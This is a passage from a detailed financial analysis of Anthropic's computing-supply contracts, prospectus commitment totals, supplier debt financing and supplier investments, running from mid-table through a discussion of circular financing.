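| Nscale | Cloud service, 460 megawatts, West Virginia | Up to $44.6 billion | 6 years | $7.4 billion |
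| Lambda | Cloud service, 350 megawatts, Texas | $35 billion | — | — |
| Akamai | Cloud service | About $11.6 billion | 7 years | $1.7 billion |
| Volta Infra | Cloud service, 121 megawatts, Norway | $10 billion | 6 years | $1.7 billion |
| CoreWeave | Cloud service | $6.8 billion (reported) | — | — |
| Riot Platforms | Probably a building, 191 megawatts | $9.1 billion | 20 years | $0.5 billion |
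| TeraWulf | Building, 401 megawatts, Kentucky | — | 20 years | — |

**Nscale** will supply Anthropic from the first building of its Monarch campus, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Aker, an Nscale shareholder, gave the first public confirmation when it announced a $45 billion contract in a regulatory notice, and Reuters then named Anthropic as the customer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale put the value at "up to" $44.6 billion in a share-sale document filed in September 2026, so the $45 billion figure is a rounded maximum.

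**Volta** was seven months old when it signed and had launched publicly about a week earlier, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (2026). Two former infrastructure executives from the investment firm Brookfield run the company. It rents Tydal, a hydro-powered campus in Norway, from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer. The site can run 121 megawatts of computing equipment, so the 133 megawatts in some reports probably includes cooling and other overheads.

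**Lambda**'s contract has no published length, but its price suggests about six years, the same term as Nscale's and Volta's contracts.

Akamai is a much older company, best known for delivering other companies' websites quickly. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found the Akamai agreement only in Akamai's filings. Anthropic's annual payments equal about 39% of Akamai's revenue. Akamai described the agreement as "no longer immaterial", which suggests it was much smaller at first.

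CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, announced its Anthropic deal in a press release. Cape Fear Advisors gives the reported value as $6.8 billion but did not find the deal in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name CoreWeave as a supplier either. A list of deals drawn only from the prospectus would therefore miss both CoreWeave and Akamai, although Anthropic's overall total could still include its payments to them.

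### What a building lease leaves out

When Anthropic rents a building, it also has to pay for chips, a network to connect them, staff to run the machines and possibly electricity.

Judging by its price, Riot's $9.1 billion deal appears to cover only a building. The rent averages about $455 million a year over 20 years for 191 megawatts. If Anthropic filled the space with TPUs leased at the rent estimated for its Broadcom contract, the chips would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or three times as much as the building. At a constant rent, they would add more than $27 billion over the 20 years.

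TeraWulf's lease in Kentucky covers about twice as much power as Riot's. At Riot's price, it would cost about $19 billion over 20 years, again excluding chips. The reconstruction of the tally includes no figure for TeraWulf's rent, which is another reason to think the tally is too low.

Fluidstack's $50 billion plan, which began with sites in Texas and New York, is harder to classify because it seems to cover both buildings and chips. At some sites Fluidstack is a tenant as well as a supplier. In Louisiana, Hut 8 is building a data centre that Fluidstack rents to house Anthropic's leased TPUs. Hut 8's income therefore depends on Fluidstack, a young company, as well as on Anthropic.

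### How a small supplier borrows to build

Nscale could not pay for Anthropic's data centre out of its own sales. It expected revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the Anthropic contract is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue on a yearly basis.

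Suppliers in this position borrow against the contract, typically through a special-purpose vehicle that holds the contract, the chips and the lease on the building. Anthropic's payments go to the vehicle, which must pay its lenders before its owners. If the supplier gets into trouble, the lenders can take the chips and usually the right to Anthropic's payments.

The lenders take two risks. The supplier might never finish the data centre, in which case Anthropic owes little or nothing, or the supplier might finish it and Anthropic might stop paying several years later.

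Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic project when it filed its share-sale document in September, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*. Nscale's total debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September, but an amended filing in November showed that the Anthropic campus needed at least $30 billion more.

The interest rate on that money could decide whether the project makes a profit. The next table assumes that Nscale borrows $30 billion and repays it in equal yearly amounts over the six-year contract, during which Anthropic pays an average of $7.4 billion a year.

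| Interest rate | Nscale's yearly repayment | Left from Anthropic's yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $6.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 9% | $6.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 12% | $7.3 billion | $0.1 billion |

Nscale would have to cover staff, repairs and possibly electricity from what is left. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, electricity would cost about $0.2 billion a year, so the project would lose money at 12%. But the building will outlast the contract, so Nscale could spread some of the debt over a longer period. It could also raise part of the money by selling shares.

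Nvidia has so far helped finance Nscale, committing $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing (loans that can turn into shares) that Nscale agreed in September. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the day of Nscale's November filing. According to Dina, The Information reported that investors expect Nvidia to make fewer such deals as a result. Nvidia also has no obligation to give Nscale priority when chips are scarce.

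Volta's financing shows how lenders view this kind of project. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that JPMorgan began approaching lenders in August about a $5 billion debt package. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) report in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that by October the lenders were wary, and the debt carried high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings.

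One reason for caution is that Volta has committed to paying rent for longer than Anthropic has committed to paying Volta. The lease at Tydal lasts 16 years, though Volta can leave after ten, while its contract with Anthropic lasts only six. Bitdeer expects about $4.7 billion in rent over the full lease, an average of $294 million a year. If the lease and the contract start at about the same time and the rent is level, Volta would owe about $1.2 billion for the four years between the end of the contract and its first chance to leave the lease.

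### Letters of credit and backstops

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a landlord or lender if the bank's customer fails to. The bank then tries to recover the money from the customer. J.P. Morgan reportedly provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit for Volta. If it secures the rent at Tydal, it would cover about four and a half years, slightly more than the gap between the two contracts.

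A technology company can make a similar promise. TeraWulf announced in August 2025 that Google would back $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's New York site, in return for rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Hut 8 later announced that Google would also backstop the 15-year lease on its Louisiana site. Google had a commercial reason to help because both sites will hold its TPUs.

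These rent guarantees protect the landlords' lenders if Fluidstack cannot pay, including if Anthropic has stopped paying Fluidstack. They do much less for Anthropic, because they do not speed up construction of the data centres.

Lambda's landlord, Hut 8, may have similar protection without a separate guarantee. Nvidia reportedly holds the lease, so Hut 8 would still collect its rent from Nvidia if Lambda failed.

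Under the arrangement discussed in June 2026, Google would go further and back Anthropic's own leases directly. Anthropic already owes Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud services. If Anthropic defaulted, Google could lose that income and also have to pay Anthropic's rent.

### Who loses if a supplier fails to deliver

If a supplier failed to deliver capacity, it and its lenders would bear most of the direct financial loss. Anthropic would presumably owe nothing for the undelivered capacity, but it could lose any deposit it had paid.

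The supplier's shareholders would take the first loss, but small suppliers have little equity to absorb it. Volta raised $300 million from investors in August, 6% of the $5 billion it wants to borrow. Lenders would bear any further loss, though they could sell any chips already delivered. These would be Nvidia chips, which should be easier to sell than TPUs. Bitdeer would lose the rent on Tydal until it found another tenant, unless a guarantor covered it.

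Anthropic would mostly lose time. Each month's delay at Nscale's 460-megawatt building would cost Anthropic up to $2.4 billion in sales, based on the generous estimate of revenue per megawatt used for the Louisiana campus. Anthropic could rent other capacity at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, but it would probably pay more.

Delays would also make it harder for Anthropic to leave SpaceX. It can leave from April 2027, but Nscale's first building should not open until late that year, and TeraWulf's Kentucky site will open in stages into 2028. Anthropic will probably keep most of the SpaceX capacity until then.

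### Contract length and the life of a chip

AI chips usually still work after five or six years, but they lose value because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. At some point, it becomes more profitable to use the space and power for a newer system. Anthropic's TPU leases last five years, and cloud companies commonly spread the cost of their servers over five or six.

A six-year contract therefore covers most or all of a chip's useful life. That suits the supplier and its lenders, who can recover most of the cost before the machines become hard to rent out. Anthropic takes the risk that prices fall. If Nscale's building opens in late 2027, the contract will run until late 2033. If the market price of a given amount of computing fell by 25% a year, Anthropic would be paying about four times the market price in the sixth year, unless the contract lets it replace the chips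 or renegotiate.

Akamai's seven-year contract runs slightly longer than the usual life of a server, so Akamai may have to replace some equipment before the contract ends. In buildings leased for 20 years, Anthropic can install new chips about every five years, but newer systems may need more power per cabinet and different cooling. The landlord or Anthropic could then have to pay to refit the building, depending on the lease.

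SpaceX carries more of this risk. If its GPUs fall behind after March 2027, Anthropic can end the deal on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX would then have to find another use for them.

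## How Anthropic's prospectus counts its commitments

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to pay $900.9 billion under purchase contracts and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November. It is $384 billion more than the tally The Information had published two months earlier. Some of the difference comes from new and enlarged deals, but much of it comes from a broader count that includes leases running as late as 2045.

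### Two totals of almost the same size

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL on 29 September. That is within $1 billion of the tally, but the two totals include different deals. The table compares the draft with the tally as reconstructed from press reports. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a dash means the total has no amount for that company.

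| Counterparty | Tally (reconstructed) | Draft prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 200 | 111.1 |
| Broadcom | — | 161.2 |
| Amazon | Over 100 | 110 |
| SpaceX | 45 | 84.5 |
| Microsoft | 30 | 31.4 |
| AMD | — | Over 20 |
| Fluidstack | 50 | — |
| Nscale | 45 | — |
| Lambda | 35 | — |
| **Total** | **Over 505** | **Over 518.2** |

Only four companies have an amount in both columns, totaling about $375 billion in the tally and $337 billion in the draft. The amounts for the remaining suppliers happen to offset the difference.

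The draft also gives the first dollar figure for AMD, more than $20 billion. The reconstruction leaves only $12 billion unexplained, so The Information probably did count AMD's gigawatts without including a dollar amount for them.

Calling the total "at least" $518 billion is slightly misleading. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts are minimums, but SpaceX's $84.5 billion is the most Anthropic could pay, and the AMD amount is an expectation. If Anthropic ended the SpaceX deal early, it could spend less than $518 billion without breaking any contract.

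Anthropic told investors that about 80% of the sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom leases and the three cloud minimums add up to $413.7 billion, which is 79.8% of $518.2 billion. The other 20% is therefore the AMD deal and the SpaceX deal, which either side could end on 90 days' notice.

### Purchases, leases and liabilities

Anthropic's public filings sort its commitments by accounting category, which press tallies generally do not.

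- A **purchase obligation** is a contractual promise to buy a fixed or minimum amount of goods or services in the future. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum with Amazon is an example.
- A **lease not yet begun** is a signed contract to rent a particular building or set of machines that the owner has not yet handed over.
- A **balance-sheet liability** is an amount that a company already owes on the date of its accounts, usually because the other side has delivered something.

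Most of Anthropic's commitments are not liabilities, because the suppliers have not delivered yet. Anthropic owes Amazon for computing only after Amazon provides it, and Anthropic then records each bill as an expense. The bill is a liability until Anthropic pays it. The full $110 billion will never appear on the balance sheet at once, even though Anthropic can't easily get out of paying it.

A lease works differently. Once it begins, the present value of the remaining rent becomes a liability, as with the Broadcom chips. Present value is lower than the sum of the payments because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. At 8% interest, a five-year lease costing $1 billion a year starts as a liability of about $4.0 billion. A 20-year lease at the same rent starts at about $9.8 billion, less than half of the $20 billion the tenant will pay.

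Global Data Center Hub reports both categories from the October filing. In the first half of 2026, purchase commitments grew almost fivefold, from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion. Leases that had not yet begun grew more than sixfold, from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion, and should all start by the end of 2028.

These leases will make Anthropic look much more indebted on its balance sheet. About half of the $321.4 billion matches the Broadcom leases, which last five years. If the other half were 20-year leases with level rent, the total liability, discounted at 8%, would be roughly $207 billion. That is a rough upper estimate, because Anthropic will have paid down some leases before others start.

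Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) likewise describes the early November total as neither debt fully due now nor spending that has already happened. Anthropic has still agreed to pay these amounts, and a lender or shareholder who looked only at the balance sheet would miss most of them. Companies therefore list such commitments in the notes to their accounts.

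### The missing total in the October filing

Anthropic left the total blank in the prospectus it made public on 26 October. Readers had to calculate their own totals, which differed widely.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in seven contracts. The individual amounts known at the time reproduce this total almost exactly:

| Counterparty | Billions of dollars | Kind of amount |
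|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Lease payments |
| SpaceX | 120.5 | Maximum |
| Google | 114.5 | Minimum |
| Amazon | 110.0 | Minimum |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | Minimum |
| Nscale | 44.6 | Maximum |
| Lambda | 35 | Reported price |
| **Total** | **630.7** | |

Compared with the draft, this list drops AMD and adds $79.6 billion for Nscale and Lambda. The other $52.9 billion of increases is for SpaceX, Microsoft and Google, including $36 billion for SpaceX.

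Tully put the non-cancellable share at 70%, or $441 billion. Broadcom and the three cloud minimums total $430.6 billion, or 68%, so Tully probably rounded the percentage before converting it to dollars. The non-cancellable amount had grown since the draft, but its share had shrunk, mainly because the list now included Nscale and Lambda, which are not part of the $430.6 billion.

Kahn reported at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The $475 billion includes "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, the sum of their four amounts in the table. Like the draft's total, the $389.9 billion includes SpaceX's maximum.

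Parekh and Mowshowitz both arrived at about $800 billion. Their totals most likely include the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to buy for 2028 to 2031, which is estimated to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding that cost and AMD's $20 billion to the seven contracts gives $776 billion to $801 billion.

Adding up the accounting categories gives a similar total. Global Data Center Hub reports about $245 billion of further minimum obligations from agreements that Anthropic signed or amended after 30 June. Together with the purchase commitments and leases at that date, they come to $832 billion. But Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures overlap, so the sum is probably too high. For example, a contract that Anthropic signed in spring and amended in summer could be counted twice.

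### From $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion

On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the figure it had previously left blank, giving total commitments of $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) explains that the total covers purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not begun and deals signed after 30 September.

The increase from "about $800 billion" to $895.4 billion in a week is not a reliable measure of new deals, because the two figures include different commitments. Anthropic's own total leaves out the 2028 to 2031 TPU estimate, which the $800 billion seems to include. The only increase Rijo identifies between the two versions is a $6.8 billion rise in Google's minimum. Anthropic also moved the date of its accounts from 30 June to 30 September. The October version gave no total, so the true change that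 week is unknown.

With Google's increase, the seven large contracts come to $637.5 billion, leaving about $258 billion of the November total. Akamai, Volta and CoreWeave could account for $28 billion of that. The remaining $230 billion is probably mostly for buildings and power. Anthropic is leasing about 4.5 gigawatts of TPUs through Broadcom and has to rent space for them. At the price of Riot's lease, about $48 billion per gigawatt over 20 years, that space would cost roughly $216 billion.

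The match is encouraging but rough. It assumes that Anthropic's total includes the full $120.5 billion SpaceX deal. If Anthropic counted only the part of that deal that neither side can cancel, the amount left for buildings, power and unnamed suppliers would be around $100 billion higher.

The total rose by another $5.5 billion on 10 November, to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports when the added payments fall due, but not which contract they come from. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

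| | 2 November | 10 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 0.9 |
| Due before the end of 2030 | 447.5 | 451.6 | 4.1 |
| Due later | 447.9 | 449.3 | 1.4 |
| **Total** | **895.4** | **900.9** | **5.5** |

The row for payments due before the end of 2030 includes the first 12 months. About three quarters of the increase falls before 2031, and Anthropic has to pay some of it within a year. This timing looks more like an extra order for computing than a 20-year building lease, where most of the rent would be due after 2030.

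A week later, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day it priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, with about 956 million coming from the company and the rest from existing shareholders. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day. The final prospectus followed the pricing, so its commitment total could differ slightly from the 10 November figure of $900.9 billion.

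### What the $900.9 billion leaves out

Some of Anthropic's agreements have no fixed price. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic estimated that these could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity. The TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 makes up $125 billion to $150 billion of this. The other $25 billion or so may well be the AMD deal, since the draft gave a figure of more than $20 billion for it.

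Adding this estimate to the 10 November total gives between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion. Anthropic could end up paying that much, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a US data-centre company's contract to buy power, Global Data Center Hub reports. It would have to pay only if that company failed to. The total probably excludes this guarantee too, because it is neither a purchase nor a lease. It probably also excludes fuel costs that landlords can pass on without a cap, because the amount isn't fixed in advance.

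### When the payments fall due

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest from 2031 to 2045. The $451.6 billion almost certainly includes the $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months. Reports on the filing describe the payments after 2030 as the "balance" or the "remaining commitments", which implies that the first-year amount is not counted separately.

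EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that most of the longer-term commitments in the 2 November version fall after 2030. This is consistent with the figures only if the sum due by 2030 includes the first year. In that case, $377.7 billion of the longer-term commitments falls before 2031 and $447.9 billion after. If the sum excludes the first year, $447.5 billion falls before 2031 and $378.1 billion after.

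The next table divides the 10 November total into periods that don't overlap.

| Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Payments are heaviest between late 2027 and 2030, when they average more than twice the tally's ten-year average of $52 billion a year. By then Anthropic should be paying for the TPUs due from 2027, the Nscale campus and more cloud capacity.

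Anthropic's committed payments fall steeply between 2031 and 2045, which the average for those years doesn't show. The Google and Microsoft minimums end in 2033, and Amazon's ends in April 2036. Five-year chip leases that begin in 2027 or 2028 will end by about 2033. So most of what Anthropic has agreed to pay after 2036 must be for buildings and power. Its actual bills in those years will be higher than the commitments, because the buildings will need new chips that Anthropic has not ordered.

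The totals also shouldn't be compared without their dates. The draft's $518 billion covers about a decade, while the $900.9 billion covers about 19 years. Anthropic's scheduled payments through the end of 2030 add up to less than either the draft's total or the tally.

### Conditions and termination rights

About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total, or 24%, came from agreements that one side has the right to terminate, or that depend on the supplier's financing, sites or permits.

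Only $4.3 billion of this was due in the first 12 months, or 6% of that year's payments, compared with about 25% of the payments due later. Anthropic's near-term commitments are therefore much firmer than its long-term ones.

The Nscale contract fits the description well, because Nscale still had to raise most of the money in November and its first building should open only after the 12-month period ends.

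The SpaceX agreements don't fit the $4.3 billion of conditional payments for the whole 12 months, even though either side can leave on 90 days' notice in 2027. Both agreements could have ended by late May 2027, and payments from June to September alone would come to about $12.4 billion, nearly three times the conditional total.

The most likely explanation is that neither company could cancel the SpaceX agreements yet when Anthropic filed the amendment. Anthropic may have treated them as ordinary commitments, or included only the payments that neither side could avoid.

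That choice affects how much of the total is fixed. Subtracting $213.8 billion from $895.4 billion leaves $681.6 billion. If this still includes SpaceX at its maximum, notice in 2027 could remove a further $100 billion or so, leaving roughly $580 billion fixed.

A condition also protects Anthropic less than an ordinary right to cancel would. If a supplier meets its condition by getting financing and permits, Anthropic has to pay even if demand for Claude has dropped. Suppliers are most likely to miss their conditions when credit is tight, and several could then miss them at once.

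### The reported $200 billion Google deal

News reports in May 2026 put Anthropic's five-year commitment for cloud computing and chips from Google at $200 billion. That figure does not appear in the draft prospectus, which lists separate amounts for Google Cloud and the Broadcom leases that total $272.3 billion.

The news reports may have assigned some of the Broadcom money to Google. They also mentioned a separate $63 billion for Broadcom, which brings their combined total to $263 billion, within 4% of the draft's. Google designs the TPUs and sells some of the hardware, so a source could reasonably have described part of the chip cost as a payment to Google. The timing fits this explanation less well, because the $63 billion was due by 2027 and the Broadcom leases run for several years after that.

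The $200 billion may instead combine Anthropic's Google Cloud minimum with its large five-year TPU lease, which would fit that figure more closely. The minimum in the draft averages about $15.2 billion a year, or $75.8 billion over five years. Adding the $125.2 billion that Anthropic will pay for the lease gives $201 billion, and the combination also matches the deal's term and description. It doesn't explain the $63 billion, though, because the smaller Broadcom lease comes to only about $36 billion.

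The reports might also have included the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031. Google would have to supply about 60% to 70% of it for the draft's Google Cloud minimum to reach $200 billion. This explanation fits a five-year deal less well, because Anthropic would be paying for much of that capacity into the 2030s.

In both of the first two explanations, the $200 billion includes chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, though the arithmetic differs. That is probably right, since the reports described the deal as covering chips as well as cloud services. If so, adding the $200 billion to the prospectus figure for Broadcom would count about $90 billion to $125 billion twice.

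## Suppliers that are also investors

Seven of the companies behind Anthropic's chips and cloud services bought $26.0 billion of its shares in November 2026, in a private sale alongside the public one. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that both sales had closed. Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's money can come back to it as payment for computing. But even if suppliers pay everything they have promised, their investments will cover only about 11% of what Anthropic has agreed to spend.

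### Vendor financing, ordinary investment and discounts

Vendor financing is money that a supplier lends to or invests in its own customer. An ordinary investor, such as a pension fund, gains only if the company does well, but a supplier that invests can also profit from the sales its money helps pay for, even if its shares in the customer later lose value.

Vendor financing also differs from a discount. In a hypothetical case, a chip maker sells a customer $10 billion of chips and helps with $2 billion of the cost.

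| | Discount | Investment | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's cash cost at first | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Sales the supplier reports | $8 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| What the supplier holds afterwards | Nothing | Shares in the customer | A right to repayment |

If the shares keep their value, the supplier has given no discount, because the customer has paid full price for its chips and sold some shares at a fair price. If the shares become worthless, the supplier has in effect given a 20% discount that does not appear in its sales figures.

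### The AMD deal

AMD agreed in July 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs and to invest up to $5 billion in the company. It also plans to use Claude widely in its own software work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). AMD is therefore becoming a shareholder in Anthropic and a bigger customer for Claude, as well as a supplier. The promise to invest is part of the supply agreement, so this is a clear case of vendor financing.

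Anthropic's draft prospectus put the AMD capacity at more than $20 billion, so AMD's investment would cover at most a quarter of the cost. But the $20 billion may include only the early deliveries. At the Nscale campus's prices, 2 gigawatts of chips would cost about $66 billion, so the true share is probably less than 8%.

AMD has already paid half of the $5 billion. In November, months before the first chips are due, it bought 30.1 million Anthropic shares for $2.5 billion, Cape Fear Advisors reports. AMD paid $83 a share, the same price as public investors, so the purchase gave Anthropic cash early but no discount on the chips.

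Meta plans to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, three times Anthropic's maximum, so AMD does not need Anthropic's order to show that it has customers.

### What Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have promised

**Amazon** began investing in 2023 and put in about $8 billion in instalments. It added $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). The additional money comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Amazon's investment therefore grows with the capacity Anthropic takes, which is very close to the AMD arrangement.

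Amazon still holds some of its early investment as interest-free notes, with $6.2 billion of principal, that can convert into shares. If the notes mature without converting, Amazon can take cash or deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, Zinner explains.

**Google** promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in the spring of 2026, with $10 billion at once and $30 billion later. Rijo found that Google can tie the $30 billion to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months and defer payment if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past. Its access to the money also depends on conditions under certain compute agreements with other companies.

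Google's conditions look more like those of an ordinary investor, but they let it withhold money when Anthropic would need it most. If sales of Claude fell, Google could hold back its investment while still requiring Anthropic to make its minimum payments for cloud services. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones from the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to meet.

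Zinner gives lower figures for the money still available under these agreements, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, probably because each company paid another instalment in May. According to GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic's $65 billion funding round that month included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The $15 billion equals the combined difference between the two sets of figures. It could instead be the first instalments, which add up to the same amount, but Zinner's lower figures would then need another explanation.

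Google paid another $10 billion in November, when it used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering. That purchase reduces the financing still available from Google by up to $10 billion.

In November 2025, **Microsoft** promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and **Nvidia** promised up to $10 billion. Microsoft bought another $1 billion of shares a year later. Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that this fulfilled Nvidia's earlier promise.

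Nvidia supplies Anthropic only indirectly, through cloud companies that buy its GPUs. By Rijo's count, up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals use Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia will receive only part of that money, because the deals also pay for buildings, electricity and the cloud companies' profit.

The table compares each supplier's investment with Anthropic's commitment to that supplier. The investment column includes money that suppliers have promised but not yet paid. It leaves out Google's investments before 2026 and the notes that Broadcom accepts as rent.

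| Supplier | Invested or promised | Anthropic's commitment | Investment as a share of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $33 billion | At least $110.0 billion | Up to 30% |
| Google | Up to $40 billion | At least $121.3 billion | Up to 33% |
| Microsoft | Up to $6 billion | At least $47.2 billion | Up to 13% |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion | Over $20 billion | Up to 25% |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | About $161.2 billion | 0.6% |
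| Nvidia | $10 billion | None directly | — |

Microsoft's minimum comes from the final prospectus of 19 November and is $2.3 billion higher than in the early November amendment. The November sale also included $1 billion from the memory maker Micron and $0.5 billion from an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Micron had also invested in May, along with Samsung and SK hynix, the other big makers of memory chips.

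### Large stakes without votes

The suppliers in the November sale hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public but no vote except where the law requires one. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company owned by Anthropic's founders controls 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board.

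Amazon has also agreed to limit its ownership to 12% and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. Google owned 13.4% after the November sales. Cape Fear Advisors puts Amazon at 14.6%, above its limit, probably because the limit uses a broader count of shares that includes employees' options and unvested stock. Amazon's stake would be 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, which is within the range of counts in the final prospectus, about 12.4 billion to 18.1 billion.

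The prospectus gives these relationships less prominence because Anthropic's largest supplier-investors hold nonvoting shares. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the prospectus's sections on major holders and related parties cover voting shares, so they leave these investors out.

A supplier can have influence without votes because it sets prices and decides which customers get scarce chips first. Its interests as a seller can also conflict with its interests as a shareholder. Suppose Amazon charged Anthropic an extra $1 billion for computing, and Anthropic's value fell by the same amount. Amazon's 14.6% stake would lose $146 million in value. If notes it has not converted are included, its claim is 23.6%, and the loss would be $236 million. Either loss would be far smaller than the extra $1 billion Amazon received. Nvidia owns less than 1% of Anthropic, so its interest as a seller outweighs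 its interest as a shareholder by even more.

Amazon would lose much more if Anthropic failed. At the end of September 2026, it valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the total minimum that Anthropic must pay under the cloud contract. If that value fell by 10%, Amazon's loss would exceed two years of those minimum payments.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models that compete with Claude. PitchBook described Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties, and warned that if either pulled back, Anthropic's sales and funding would both suffer.

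### The circular financing argument

Financing deals between cloud companies and AI developers came up as a recurring worry in Morningstar's interview about Anthropic's share sale. The argument against them has three premises:

1. Suppliers give Anthropic money.
2. Anthropic spends it on their products, which raises their sales and share prices.
3. Without that money, Anthropic would have ordered much less.

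If all three premises are true, reported demand for AI computing is higher than the demand from people and businesses that use AI. Critics often leave out the third premise, but the argument depends on it, because a supplier that invests in a customer who would have bought the same chips anyway has not created false demand.

**Suppliers fund Anthropic, but other investors provide more.** The cloud companies' $15 billion was about 23% of the May funding round. In November, the seven suppliers' $26.0 billion was about 22% of the roughly $118 billion, before fees, that Anthropic raised from the private and public sales together. The public offering would have gone ahead without the suppliers, because its completion did not depend on the private sale.

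Money from suppliers is even smaller relative to Anthropic's total commitments. The investments in the table, plus Micron's and TSMC's purchases in November, total up to $96.5 billion. That is 11% of the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, or 15% if Anthropic also uses all $42 billion of Broadcom's notes.

This comparison understates how much supplier money matters in the short run, because the obligations run to 2045 and most of the investments come early. The $26.0 billion from November alone equals 37% of the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

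**Anthropic's orders are a small share of its biggest backers' sales.** Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the yearly value of Anthropic's supply commitments equals 1.5% of total revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Alphabet, Google's parent. The figure is 39% at Broadcom and 63% at SpaceX, but Broadcom has bought only $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, and SpaceX was not among the November buyers. The circularity argument about sales is strongest against Broadcom because of its notes and its guarantees to Anthropic's lenders.

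The effect on profits is much larger. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it raised the value of its preferred shares by about $50.5 billion after new funding rounds, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's filing. These are paper gains that Amazon could lose if Anthropic's value fell. They are a better example of circularity than the sales, since Amazon took part in the funding that supported the higher price, but outside investors paid most of the money in those rounds.

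**Customers have so far paid for most of the computing.** Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, and its compute and infrastructure bill was about $19 billion. Mowshowitz observes that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand in October. Most of the investors' money, including the suppliers', was therefore unspent.

Some of that revenue also comes through the suppliers. Sales on cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). That is about $14.6 billion. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon is still an outside customer, so the 44% mostly measures how much Anthropic depends on the cloud companies to sell its product, not how much of its revenue they provide themselves.

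Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use and for their products. This part of the revenue could be circular, and Anthropic's published totals don't separate it. But even if suppliers had provided 40% of the nine-month revenue, the other customers would have paid about $20 billion, slightly more than the whole compute bill.

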